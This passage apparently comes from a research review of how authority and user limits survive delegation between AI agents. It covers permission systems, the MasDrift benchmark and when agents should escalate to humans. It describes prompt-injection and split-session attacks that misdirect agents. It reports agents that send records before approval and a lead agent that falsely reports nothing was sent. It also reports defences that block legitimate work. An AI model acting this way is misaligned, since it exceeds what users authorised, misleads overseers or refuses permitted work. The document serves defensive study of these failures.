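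This guarantee does not by itself protect reserved actions. The manager is allowed to release payments. If "release" is among the permissions that agents can inherit, a batch agent with a valid chain back to the manager passes both tests and can release the money. To prevent this, the designer has to keep "release" off the inheritable list or attach a condition to it. Ibrahim and Li also leave it to the designer to define when one scope is narrower than another, and they only sketch depth limits and group approval. Their tests, on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, measured speed and memory. The median check took under 7 milliseconds even with nearly 800,000 stored relations, so speed is no obstacle, but the tests did not measure how much harm the framework prevents.

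### Forbidding combinations of permitted actions

Suppose one sub-agent is allowed to update supplier records, because suppliers sometimes change banks, and another is allowed to draft payments. A fraudster who can slip instructions to both could get the first to replace a supplier's account number and the second to draft a payment to the new account. Neither agent exceeds its permission, so a program that checks each action separately would find nothing wrong. Muruaga's own example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company.

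Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), keeps a list of forbidden pairs of actions. It also records, outside the models, every kind of action that agents have taken during the session, and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. When a delegator passes on a task, the list may grow but never shrink. If every bad outcome requires both actions in at least one listed pair, and APC checks actions one at a time, no permitted sequence can produce a bad outcome, because APC refuses whichever action of the pair comes second. Longer lists cover attacks that avoid the pairs, such as reading a document, copying it to a file and then sending the file to a colleague.

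The test is coarse because it compares only kinds of action. A rule against updating a supplier record and then drafting a payment would also stop a payment to one supplier after an update to another. The manager could declare in advance that the task needs both actions, but that would lift the protection for the whole session. The record also covers only one session, so the test would miss the pair if the fraudster got the account number changed on Monday and the payment run started a new session on Friday. Muruaga tested this kind of split attack and confirmed that it succeeds.

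APC also checks each action against a declaration of *intent*, in which whoever starts the session lists the resources and kinds of action the task involves. Muruaga tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers try to misdirect them. In 609 task-attack pairs, he inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results show what the outside checks can stop once an attacker controls the model.

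APC cut the success rate of attacks that sent data or money to the wrong place from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero, mainly because of the forbidden combinations. The declaration of intent was the main defense against other attacks. Success rates fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as altering a scheduled payment.

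Protection against data theft depends on the list being complete. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded once Muruaga removed one pair from it.

The checks also interfered with legitimate work. Across 949 pairings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human gave the approvals. On the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. The simulated human approved every request instantly, so the results with approvals don't account for the attention a real person would have to give.

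### Tying permissions to a purpose

DelegateGuard labels data by its source and limits where each agent may send data with a given label, rather than listing forbidden combinations. An agent that reads a confidential contract can't then send it to an outside address, because its permission doesn't include that address. Each permission also names a purpose, such as "summarise the contract", and a sub-agent may receive only that purpose or a part of it, such as "format the summary".

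Cancelling a permission cancels every permission derived from it. That would have stopped the batch agent that kept working after the manager cancelled the run on Thursday night.

Tran-Truong and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, through 45 workflows containing malicious instructions. Data leaked in 38 without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard, which also let all 45 harmless versions finish. The nine leaks all happened in code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The researchers prove that checks like DelegateGuard, which ignore what a message contains, cannot prevent such leaks because they must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret alike. In a separate set of scripted runs, a monitor that read the content stopped every leak but let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish.

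A plain list of approved destinations had the same overall leak rate as DelegateGuard in those scripted runs. The more elaborate permissions helped in ten special cases, where an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten and the plain list blocked none.

Both systems depend on someone writing the first permission correctly. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to that permission, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though DelegateGuard enforced it correctly.

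### What developers provide and what they tell their models

Few of these protections are standard. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular agent-building toolkits, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits on what a sub-agent may do. They ran a scenario in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They also read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Those rules restrict which server a credential works on but do not narrow authority at each hand-off. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, though anyone can check their findings against the public code and rules.

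In a test version of OpenAI's interface for running several agents, sub-agents share the tools available to the original request. This satisfies attenuation, which lets an agent pass on all of its permissions, but it gives the batch agent every tool the lead agent has. A developer who wants the batch agent to have fewer tools has to add that restriction.

AI companies also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command that gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different levels of authority. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Text in a tool's output has no authority by default, so a lead agent that receives a sub-agent's report as tool output should treat any instructions in it as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in details their instructions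 leave out while carefully controlling side effects.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers sub-agents more directly. When Claude directs sub-agents, it has the same role towards them that the businesses and people who instruct Claude have towards it. Claude weighs what the sub-agents send back as information and is not bound to obey it. If an agent that cannot approve something itself passes on an approval, Claude should treat this as a report that somebody approved, which Abadi and colleagues would call quoting. A batch agent that followed this rule would not release $48,000 just because the lead agent said the manager had agreed.

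These rules cover situations that a permission list might miss, but they work only if the model follows them. Dantuluri and Sundi propose a stricter standard: an agent must be unable to exceed the authority it received, even if an attacker fully controls its model. Only checks outside the model can meet this standard. It makes sense to use both approaches for the payment run, with the bank enforcing the reserved action and the model's training handling cases that nobody wrote down.

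### What a permission cannot establish

Suppose the $48,000 invoice is fraudulent and the manager approves the batch without noticing. The batch agent has a valid chain of delegation, a permitted action and an approval for exactly this payment, so every check passes and the company loses the money. The agent would also pass every check if it left the invoice out without telling anyone, which had an agency loss of $655 in the earlier calculation. Muruaga excludes this problem from APC's aims. The system limits which actions agents can take and in what combinations, but does not judge whether a permitted action serves the manager's purpose.

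One reply is that a designer can write part of the purpose into the permission, as APC's declaration of intent does. The falls in destruction and manipulation show that this can work when the harmful action is of a different kind from those the task requires. An agent asked to summarise invoices has no reason to delete files, so refusing deletions does little to hinder its work.

The evidence is much weaker when the harmful action looks like the task, as a fraudulent payment does in a payment run. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got past APC, 14 used the same kind of action as the legitimate job, such as creating a calendar event during a task that involved writing to the calendar. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that caused harm with a single action still succeeded.

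DelegateGuard compares the purpose an agent states for an action with the purpose in its permission. These purpose labels do not close the gap, because an agent can misstate its purpose. Attacks that did so failed in the tests, but Tran-Truong and colleagues attribute this to the limits on data and destinations, which still applied.

A designer can catch more problems by checking the details of an action. The bank could refuse any payment to an account that was not on file when the month began, unless the manager confirms that particular account. This rule would stop the $48,000 invoice without anyone having to decide whether it is genuine, but it would also delay payments to honest suppliers who have changed banks. APC leaves such checks to other tools, so its results don't show how well this one would work. The tests of both systems also used deliberate attacks, so they provide little evidence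 about honest mistakes such as a badly worded hand-off. Somebody also has to think of the rule before the invoice arrives. Otherwise, the manager's concern about new bank accounts exists only in the instructions that one agent writes for the next.

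## Testing whether the principal's limits survive delegation

If the manager's rule exists only in the instructions that agents write for each other, whether it survives depends on how faithfully they pass it on. Companies face a similar problem. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firms eventually stop gaining from growth because each new layer of management reduces the control of the person at the top.

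### A constant loss at every level

Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is *a* at every level, then in a firm with *n* levels:

cumulative control = *a*ⁿ⁻¹

With *a* = 0.9, one hand-off leaves 0.9 of the original intentions, two leave 0.81 and three leave 0.73.

This can happen even when everyone is loyal. Williamson relied on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed material along a chain and changed it without noticing. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and by the end it had become a recognisable cat.

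The model assumes that nobody further down restores what an earlier level lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, find this reasonable because an instruction that the boss has garbled is unlikely to reach the worker intact. That holds if each person hears only from the one above, but a worker who can look up the original instruction could recover what was lost, and AI agents could look it up with very little effort.

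*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that delegate to other robots. It models the consent that remains after each hand-off as a function of the consent before it, the receiving robot's misinterpretation, and any change in circumstances. Haklidir doesn't specify the function and calls the notation conceptual, so it can't be used to predict how much consent a hand-off loses. A separate risk score is used to decide when to ask the person again, based on how irreversible the action is, how old the consent is, how many hand-offs there have been, and how ambiguous the request was. The score doesn't measure whether the person's limits reached the robot that acts, and nobody has calibrated its weights.

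### How MasDrift tests delegation

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave the name "constraint drift" to cases where a rule stops governing what agents do, even if it still appears in their messages. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for measuring this drift in limits on authority. The benchmark, MasDrift, has 600 harmless office tasks in eight fields, including finance, law and healthcare, with no attackers or malicious agents.

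One task closely resembles the vendor payments. The user asks the agents to check pending payments and draft a batch, but not to issue, confirm or post anything before approval. The agents have tools to read the payment queue, retrieve purchase orders and draft the batch. They also have tools to pay the vendors, email them confirmations and post to the ledger, so any agent can finish the whole workflow without approval. The average task has about four required steps, three reserved actions and eleven tools.

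At each hand-off, a limit reaches the receiving agent intact, weakened or not at all. *Authorisation drift* occurs when a limit is weakened or lost before it reaches the agent that should act under it. Widening a permission or treating approval as already given counts as weakening the limit. This definition builds on the rule of attenuation.

Xu and colleagues compared nine arrangements. One was a single agent with all the tools. Four were peer networks, in which any agent could hand work to any other. Three of these had two, four or eight agents, and the fourth had four agents with specialised roles. The other four arrangements were hierarchies, in which supervisors divided up the work and workers at the bottom carried it out. Three of these had one, two or three levels below the lead agent (3, 7 or 15 agents in total), and the fourth was a specialised version with two levels. Three levels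 is realistic, because Anthropic's coding tool lets sub-agents nest that deep, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Five of the six model configurations used one model throughout: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth combined a Sol lead agent with Nano sub-agents.

The scoring software uses fixed rules to check whether the agents completed every required step and whether a reserved action took effect. A language model judges whether the limit was lost and whether sensitive information reached someone who shouldn't have it. On 132 runs that people had labelled, the model detected 83% of the lost limits, and 96% of the losses it reported were real.

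### What happened as the hierarchies grew

These are the averages for the five single-model teams, in percent of tasks.

| Arrangement | Took a reserved action | Lost the limit | Completed all required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4 | Not applicable | 85.1 |
| Two peers | 0.8 | 9.6 | 87.0 |
| Four peers | 0.8 | 10.7 | 86.3 |
| Eight peers | 0.6 | 9.9 | 85.7 |
| Four specialised peers | 0.6 | 10.0 | 85.7 |
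| One-level hierarchy | 2.7 | 14.7 | 93.9 |
| Two-level hierarchy | 11.7 | 10.4 | 98.1 |
| Three-level hierarchy | 19.8 | 12.9 | 98.6 |
| Two-level specialised hierarchy | 12.6 | 10.5 | 97.9 |

Peer networks took reserved actions in 0.7% of tasks on average, compared with 11.7% for hierarchies. Hierarchies also completed more of the work. But a third level would be a poor choice for the payment run, because it added only 0.4 points of completed work while unauthorised actions rose by 8.1 points.

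Peer networks were safer in some respects, but with DeepSeek they leaked sensitive information in 9.5% to 18.0% of tasks, compared with 8.0% to 12.7% for hierarchies using the same model.

Williamson's model doesn't fit these results well. If each hand-off lost 10% of the limits that reached it, 37% of the losses over three hand-offs would occur at the first. In the three-level hierarchies, 71.9% did, and in every other type of arrangement the share was higher still. (The numbering seems to follow the order in which hand-offs happened, because some losses in one-level hierarchies are recorded at the second. A three-level hierarchy has fourteen downward hand-offs, so a constant loss would put even fewer at the first.)

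Teams with more levels also didn't consistently lose the limit more often. The all-Sol team lost it in 63.5% of tasks with one level and 50.5% with three. If each level had lost the limit at the one-level rate, the three-level figure would have been 95%. The all-Nano team comes closer to a constant rate of loss per level, at 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.7% for one, two and three levels, but those percentages represent only about 6, 9 and 16 tasks.

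A single measure of control also hides the difference between pursuing the user's goal and respecting the user's limit. As the hierarchies grew, the agents did more of what the user had asked for, but also more of what the user had forbidden.

The first hand-off may be different because the lead agent has to turn the user's request into a brief. In one task, a doctor asked for a draft consultation note to sign before it went back to the referring doctor. The lead agent, running on Sol, wrote a brief of about 1,700 characters that said to mark the note for signature but never said not to send it, so the agents further down had no such limit to pass on. A supervisor then passed on an empty message, and three workers sent the note, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside records system.

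The evidence about the first hand-off comes mostly from one model, Sol, whose teams account for about three quarters of the losses that the judge located. Only 52.7% of DeepSeek's located losses were at the first hand-off. The counts also contain an error somewhere, since the breakdown includes 733 losses for Qwen, whose reported loss rates imply about 55.

### Most violations did not follow a detected loss

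Xu and colleagues attribute the violations to supervisors, which restate the user's limits for the agents that have the tools. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Qwen's three-level hierarchy took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only 1.3%. Even if every lost limit led to a violation, that leaves 32.2% of tasks in which an agent took a reserved action although the limit had apparently survived. The judge missed about one in six losses on the labelled runs, which is far too few to account for the difference.

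Larger hierarchies also made more tool calls. Qwen's made 14 per task with one level and 70 with three. But reserved actions rose from about 6 to 153 per 100 tasks, so they also became more common per call. More chances to make a mistake therefore don't fully explain the increase.

The agents' prompts may have contributed. Workers in the hierarchies were told to complete their briefs "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools, and supervisors were told to call any relevant tool that still seemed useful after the workers reported back. Peers had no such instructions. OpenAI had noticed that Sol overreached more when its prompt stressed persistence, and something similar may have happened here. Supervisors were also told to include a heading for the user's authorisation boundary, so the prompts didn't only encourage finishing the work. Giving peers and workers the same instructions about persistence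 would help separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the prompts.

The comparison between depths has a similar problem. Deeper hierarchies had more agents, hand-offs and tool calls, so Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the increase to depth alone. Eight peers are also an imperfect control for eight workers. A peer network could make at most six hand-offs, so at least one of the eight peers never took part. Qwen's eight-peer network also made only about ten tool calls per task.

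### A strong lead agent with cheap sub-agents

Companies may want to save money by using an expensive model for planning and cheap ones for the rest. In hierarchies, however, the mixed team of a Sol lead and Nano sub-agents took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for the all-Nano team and 1.0% for the all-Sol team.

The all-Sol and mixed teams lost the limit at similar rates, 46.5% and 50.9%, while the all-Nano team lost it in only 1.7% of tasks. Xu and colleagues conclude that Sol tends to omit the limit when it writes the brief, but that Sol workers usually hold back even without it, while Nano workers are more likely to go ahead.

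That can't be the full explanation, because the mixed team lost the limit more often with one level of hierarchy than with two (57.0% of tasks versus 37.5%), but took reserved actions much less often (2.7% versus 32.0%). With one level, Nano workers got their briefs directly from Sol. With two, there were Nano supervisors between Sol and the workers, and these supervisors may have been a large part of the problem.

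In one case, a school had requested a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review the packet before anyone sent it. The Sol lead agent passed this limit on correctly to two Nano supervisors. One supervisor handed the job to its two workers with empty messages, and both sent the record to the school. The other supervisor's branch kept the limit, so work there stopped at the draft and an agent asked the user. The lead agent then incorrectly reported that nothing had been sent.

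In this software, a hand-off carries whatever the sender wrote just before it, so an agent that writes nothing passes on an empty brief. A developer could add a simple check that rejects empty hand-offs. A tester should also read the log of actions, because the final report in this case was false.

Xu and colleagues report running all 600 tasks, but the all-Sol figures probably come from 200, since the reported token totals and counts of lost limits both fit that number. The gap between 1.0% and 24.9% is still much too large to result from the smaller sample. A company that tested Sol alone, found almost no violations and then assigned the work to Nano would have badly underestimated the risk.

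### Two ways to enforce the original limits

Xu and colleagues tested two defences, which check tool calls outside the agents doing the work. Both start with a separate model that reads the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a policy, *P*₀, with a permitted scope and a stage for each tool. The stage says whether the agents may use the tool now, after approval or never. When an agent tries to make a call *c* under a policy *P*:

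verdict(*c*, *P*) = the higher of the scope level and the stage level

The scope level is 0 if the call fits the permitted scope, 1 if this is uncertain and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stage level is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". A verdict of 0 means the call is allowed, 1 means the user must confirm it first and 2 means it is denied.

In the vendor payments task, drafting the batch scores 0 for both scope and stage, so the system goes ahead. Paying a vendor in the batch scores 0 for scope but 1 for stage, so the system asks the user first. If it isn't clear whether a purchase order belongs to this week's payments, retrieving it scores 1 for scope, so the system asks then too.

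The defences differ in which policy they use:

re-anchoring: verdict(*c*, *P*₀)

carrying the policy down the chain: verdict(*c*, *P*ₖ), where *P*ₖ ⊑ … ⊑ *P*₁ ⊑ *P*₀

Here ⊑ means "no more permissive than", and *k* is the number of hand-offs before the call. Re-anchoring compares every call with the policy written from the original request, so no hand-off can change the standard. In the second defence, a model writes a new policy at each hand-off, based on the previous policy and the subtask, and ordinary code stops the new policy from adding any authority.

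The results below are averages over all eight multi-agent arrangements, in percent of tasks.

| Team | Reserved actions: no defence | Re-anchoring | Policy carried down | Work completed: no defence | Re-anchoring | Policy carried down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen | 8.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 65.6 |
| Nano | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 85.1 |
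| Gemini | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| Sol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Sol lead, Nano sub-agents | 12.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 89.7 | 57.9 |

Carrying the policy down the chain stopped nearly all reserved actions, but it also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With Qwen, it blocked 54.5% of the required calls that agents attempted. It lowered the mixed team's work completion by 36.3 points. Re-anchoring lowered completion by at most 4.5 points for any team and by 1.6 on average. It also added fewer tokens (6.6% to 19.3%) than carrying the policy down the chain (16.2% to 42.0%).

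The agents that narrowed the policy had to guess what later agents would need. Suppose the lead agent asks a sub-agent to compare invoices with purchase orders, and the new policy sets drafting to "never". The sub-agent can't then draft the list of approved invoices, even though the manager asked for a draft, and no agent further down can restore the permission. When branches of work rejoin, the system keeps the strictest stage for each tool, so one overcautious hand-off can restrict the combined work.

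This is evidence against letting a language model decide how to narrow authority at each hand-off. It is much weaker evidence against attenuation in general, because a developer can set each sub-agent's permissions in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at each step and checking authorisation again before every privileged action. For the payment run, the developer could give the batch agent no tool for releasing money and check its other calls against the manager's request.

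Re-anchoring may work better in practice than in this test, which had no live user and automatically approved every request for confirmation. A real manager would approve some requests and refuse others. When Xu and colleagues rescored the runs as if the user had refused every request, reserved actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less for every team. Completed work fell by 5.8 points for the all-Sol team and by at most 1.1 for the others, but the agents had no chance to find another way after a refusal.

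The system asked for confirmation on only 1.1% to 2.7% of tool calls, so it wouldn't necessarily overwhelm the manager. It denied more calls outright, between 2.3% and 15.8%, and denials can also harm the user. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an agent trying to rent a flat for its user. The letting agency's agent demands too much personal data, so a security monitor ends the transaction. This protects the data, but the user may lose a deposit without getting the chance to negotiate or accept the risk.

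Part of re-anchoring's benefit may come from reminding the agents of the policy. With this defence, teams led by Sol lost the limit in about 1% of tasks, down from more than 44%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to recovering the limit from the original request. But the defence also added information about the policy to the agents' prompts, which could have improved the hand-offs. Testing the outside check without the added prompt text would show how much each contributes.

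### Do other experiments agree?

Nobody seems to have directly replicated MasDrift yet. The closest independent test is *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 1,296 episodes, a reviewing agent correctly identified a reason not to act, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a hand-off in a particular way, for example by compressing the message repeatedly or leaving the approval for someone else to sort out, and a third agent chose what to do.

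When the hand-off stated the obstacle directly, the last agent never took a forbidden action. Repeated compression weakened or lost the obstacle in 97.2% of episodes, and 31.9% ended in a forbidden action. Leaving the approval to someone else weakened the obstacle in only 76.7% of episodes, but 60.8% ended in a forbidden action. Describing a missing approval as a formality may be worse than describing it incompletely.

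Sun and colleagues then took 64 damaged hand-offs and ran each one twice under several conditions. Without a repair, 85.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. No runs did when the hand-off was repaired by restoring four things: the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. In the payments example, the repaired hand-off might read: "Do not release this batch. The finance manager has not approved it. Only the manager can. Leave it as a draft and ask." Telling the last agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the hand-off, reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%. This fits MasDrift's finding that a check at the point of action can make up for a bad hand-off. But the next agent to read the same hand-off would need its own check, because the hand-off is still damaged.

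These percentages don't show how often ordinary hand-offs fail, because the experimenters deliberately chose ways of writing that might weaken the obstacle, and the last agent had instructions to treat the hand-off as authoritative.

Single agents have a similar problem when their working memory fills up and the system replaces the earlier conversation with a summary (*compaction*). The agent is in effect delegating the task to itself. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to get approval before deleting emails. It made unapproved deletions in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Reminders help, but they don't replace a check that can block an unapproved deletion.

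Losses from compaction also seem to come early. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If every compaction lost a third of the remaining rules, almost none would be left after ten. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as instructions about what to build. Similarly, MasDrift's hierarchies kept the goal better than the limits.

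Repeated summaries caused most of the loss in an experiment on a different kind of information. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents play games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The chains learned less than a single agent that remembered all eight rounds. When each writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Going back to the original source also helped in MasDrift, but the losses there occur at different points, possibly because MasDrift's users state their limits at the start, whereas Liu's agents had to work out the rules over several rounds.

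Lead agents can also fail to pass on ordinary task details. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent told a coding agent what to build. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. This rate is a lower bound because it excludes details the lead agent passed on too late.

More recent tests of hand-offs don't necessarily measure whether limits survive. For example, *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) uses 1,039 tasks to test whether a model can continue another agent's work. Surapani and colleagues list nine things a full benchmark of authorisation should measure. MasDrift covers some of them, including whether limits survive each hand-off and how often a defence blocks legitimate work. It doesn't test whether a system rejects an expired approval or withstands an attacker who adapts to its defences.

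MasDrift's tasks are also synthetic, in English and confined to office work, so they don't cover coding agents like those in the July 2026 deletions. Each team attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences between teams are unreliable. Every user in the benchmark states the limit explicitly. Re-anchoring would remind the agents that the finance manager wants to approve the payments, but it couldn't help them decide what to do about a new bank account the manager never mentioned.

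## Setting the rule for when an agent should ask

The standard way to decide whether the checking agent should ask a human about the new bank account is to weigh the burden of asking against the harm a mistake could do.

### The basic threshold

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of being right about an invoice. If it acts, a correct decision costs nothing and an error costs a fixed amount. If it asks, the only cost is the human's time, because for now the human always knows the answer. Asking is then cheaper when

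cost of asking < (1 − *p*) × cost of an error

which rearranges to

ask if *p* < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

The right-hand side is the *escalation threshold*. If a check loses 10 units of value and an error loses 200, the threshold is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95. An agent that is right 90% of the time expects to lose 0.1 × 200 = 20 by acting and 10 by asking, so it should ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold minimises expected loss if the agent is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. (The delegation-games research used the word for the scale of an agent's preferences.) The paper also shows what happens when confidence is off by a constant amount. An agent that overrates itself by 6 points treats a 90% chance of being right as 96%, so it acts and loses 20 on average, when asking would have lost 10. Its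 effective threshold is 0.89. If it underrates itself by 6 points, its effective threshold is 1.01, so it asks about everything, including cases it is certain to get right.

The confidence threshold for acting without asking depends on the decision, not on the agent. If a question costs the manager $20 of time, the threshold for paying the $48,000 invoice is 1 − 20/48,000, or 0.9996, so an agent that is 99.9% sure should still ask. For a $60 stationery invoice in the same payment run, the threshold is only 0.67.

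### When the human can also be wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the human's answer is correct by definition. The rule is easy to extend to a human who is right with probability *q*. Asking then costs the human's time plus (1 − *q*) × the cost of an error, so the agent should

ask if *p* < *q* − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If the costs stay the same and the human is right 97% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. If the human is right 94% of the time, it falls to 0.89, so the agent that is right 90% of the time should now act.

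People make some mistakes more often than others, which a single figure for *q* doesn't show. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

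Suppose a reviewer like this never refuses a good action and catches a share *k* of the bad ones. Asking is then worthwhile only if

chance that the action is bad > cost of asking ÷ (*k* × cost of an error)

If an interruption does 10 units of harm and a bad action does 200, asking a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when the chance of a bad action is above 5%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad actions, that threshold rises to 37%. At a catch rate of 5%, it reaches 100%, so asking is never worth the interruption. Real reviewers may catch more than the testers did, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such requests. But a designer who assumes a perfect reviewer will set the agent to ask far too often, and each question leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next.

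There may not always be a right answer for the human to give. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### The thresholds that models already have

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions and behaviour. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model made its prediction in one turn of the conversation, then saw that prediction in the next turn and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

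To separate a model's caution from its estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers gave it a hint of known accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They recorded how often the model escalated at each level of accuracy, fitted a straight line, and took the point where it escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. In these runs they didn't tell the model how much worse an error was than a question, so no threshold was right or wrong. But each threshold implies a value for this, which the last column below shows, calculated by reversing the threshold formula.

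| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

A threshold over 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if the hint were always right. These figures are rough because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. Model size didn't predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that upgraded its checking agent from nano to mini, and changed nothing else, might see the questions to its manager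 drop sharply and wrongly conclude that the invoices had become easier.

The researchers then removed the hint. They inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy by finding the point on the earlier curve with the same escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but the inferred figure was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. Confidence and caution were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, had an inferred accuracy of 97% but still escalated most decisions. The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without a hint, which nobody has checked.

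Two models were then told that implementing a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. They should therefore escalate whenever their chance of being right is below 75%. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
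| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Telling Qwen the costs helped little unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs didn't help either, because Qwen made better predictions but also escalated less. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call combining stated costs with reasoning near-optimal, which seems generous when GPT-5-mini still got about one decision in eight wrong and Qwen one in five.

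Training worked better than this when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples, which showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The model then made almost every decision correctly at cost ratios from 2 to 50, and did equally well on the film task, which they had left out of the training. Without the hint, however, it made up an accuracy, typically 75% to 85%, and did the calculation correctly with the wrong number. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters more.

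So the training taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. For the payment run, somebody would have to give the checking agent its accuracy rate, perhaps after testing it on last year's invoices, whose errors the company already knows. The tests also covered only yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, and both OpenAI models predate GPT-5.6, so the company would need to test whichever model it uses.

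### Why one threshold per step is not enough

An agent can pass the threshold at every step and still probably fail the task. In a payment run with 20 independent steps, an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.96 never asks, because 0.96 is above the threshold of 0.95. The probability that all 20 steps succeed is 0.96²⁰, or 44%.

A run that will probably contain a mistake may still be acceptable. If each error costs 200 regardless of the others, as with 20 separate overpayments, the expected losses add up to 20 × 0.04 × 200 = 160. Asking at every step would cost 200, so the agent should keep going without asking.

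The calculation changes if one failure ruins the whole task. Suppose the bank rejects the payment file if it contains any error, and a rejection costs 400 whether the file has one error or five.

| Policy | Cost of questions | Expected cost of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.558 × 400 = 223 | 223 |
| Ask at ten steps | 100 | 0.335 × 400 = 134 | 234 |
| Ask at every step | 200 | 0 | 200 |

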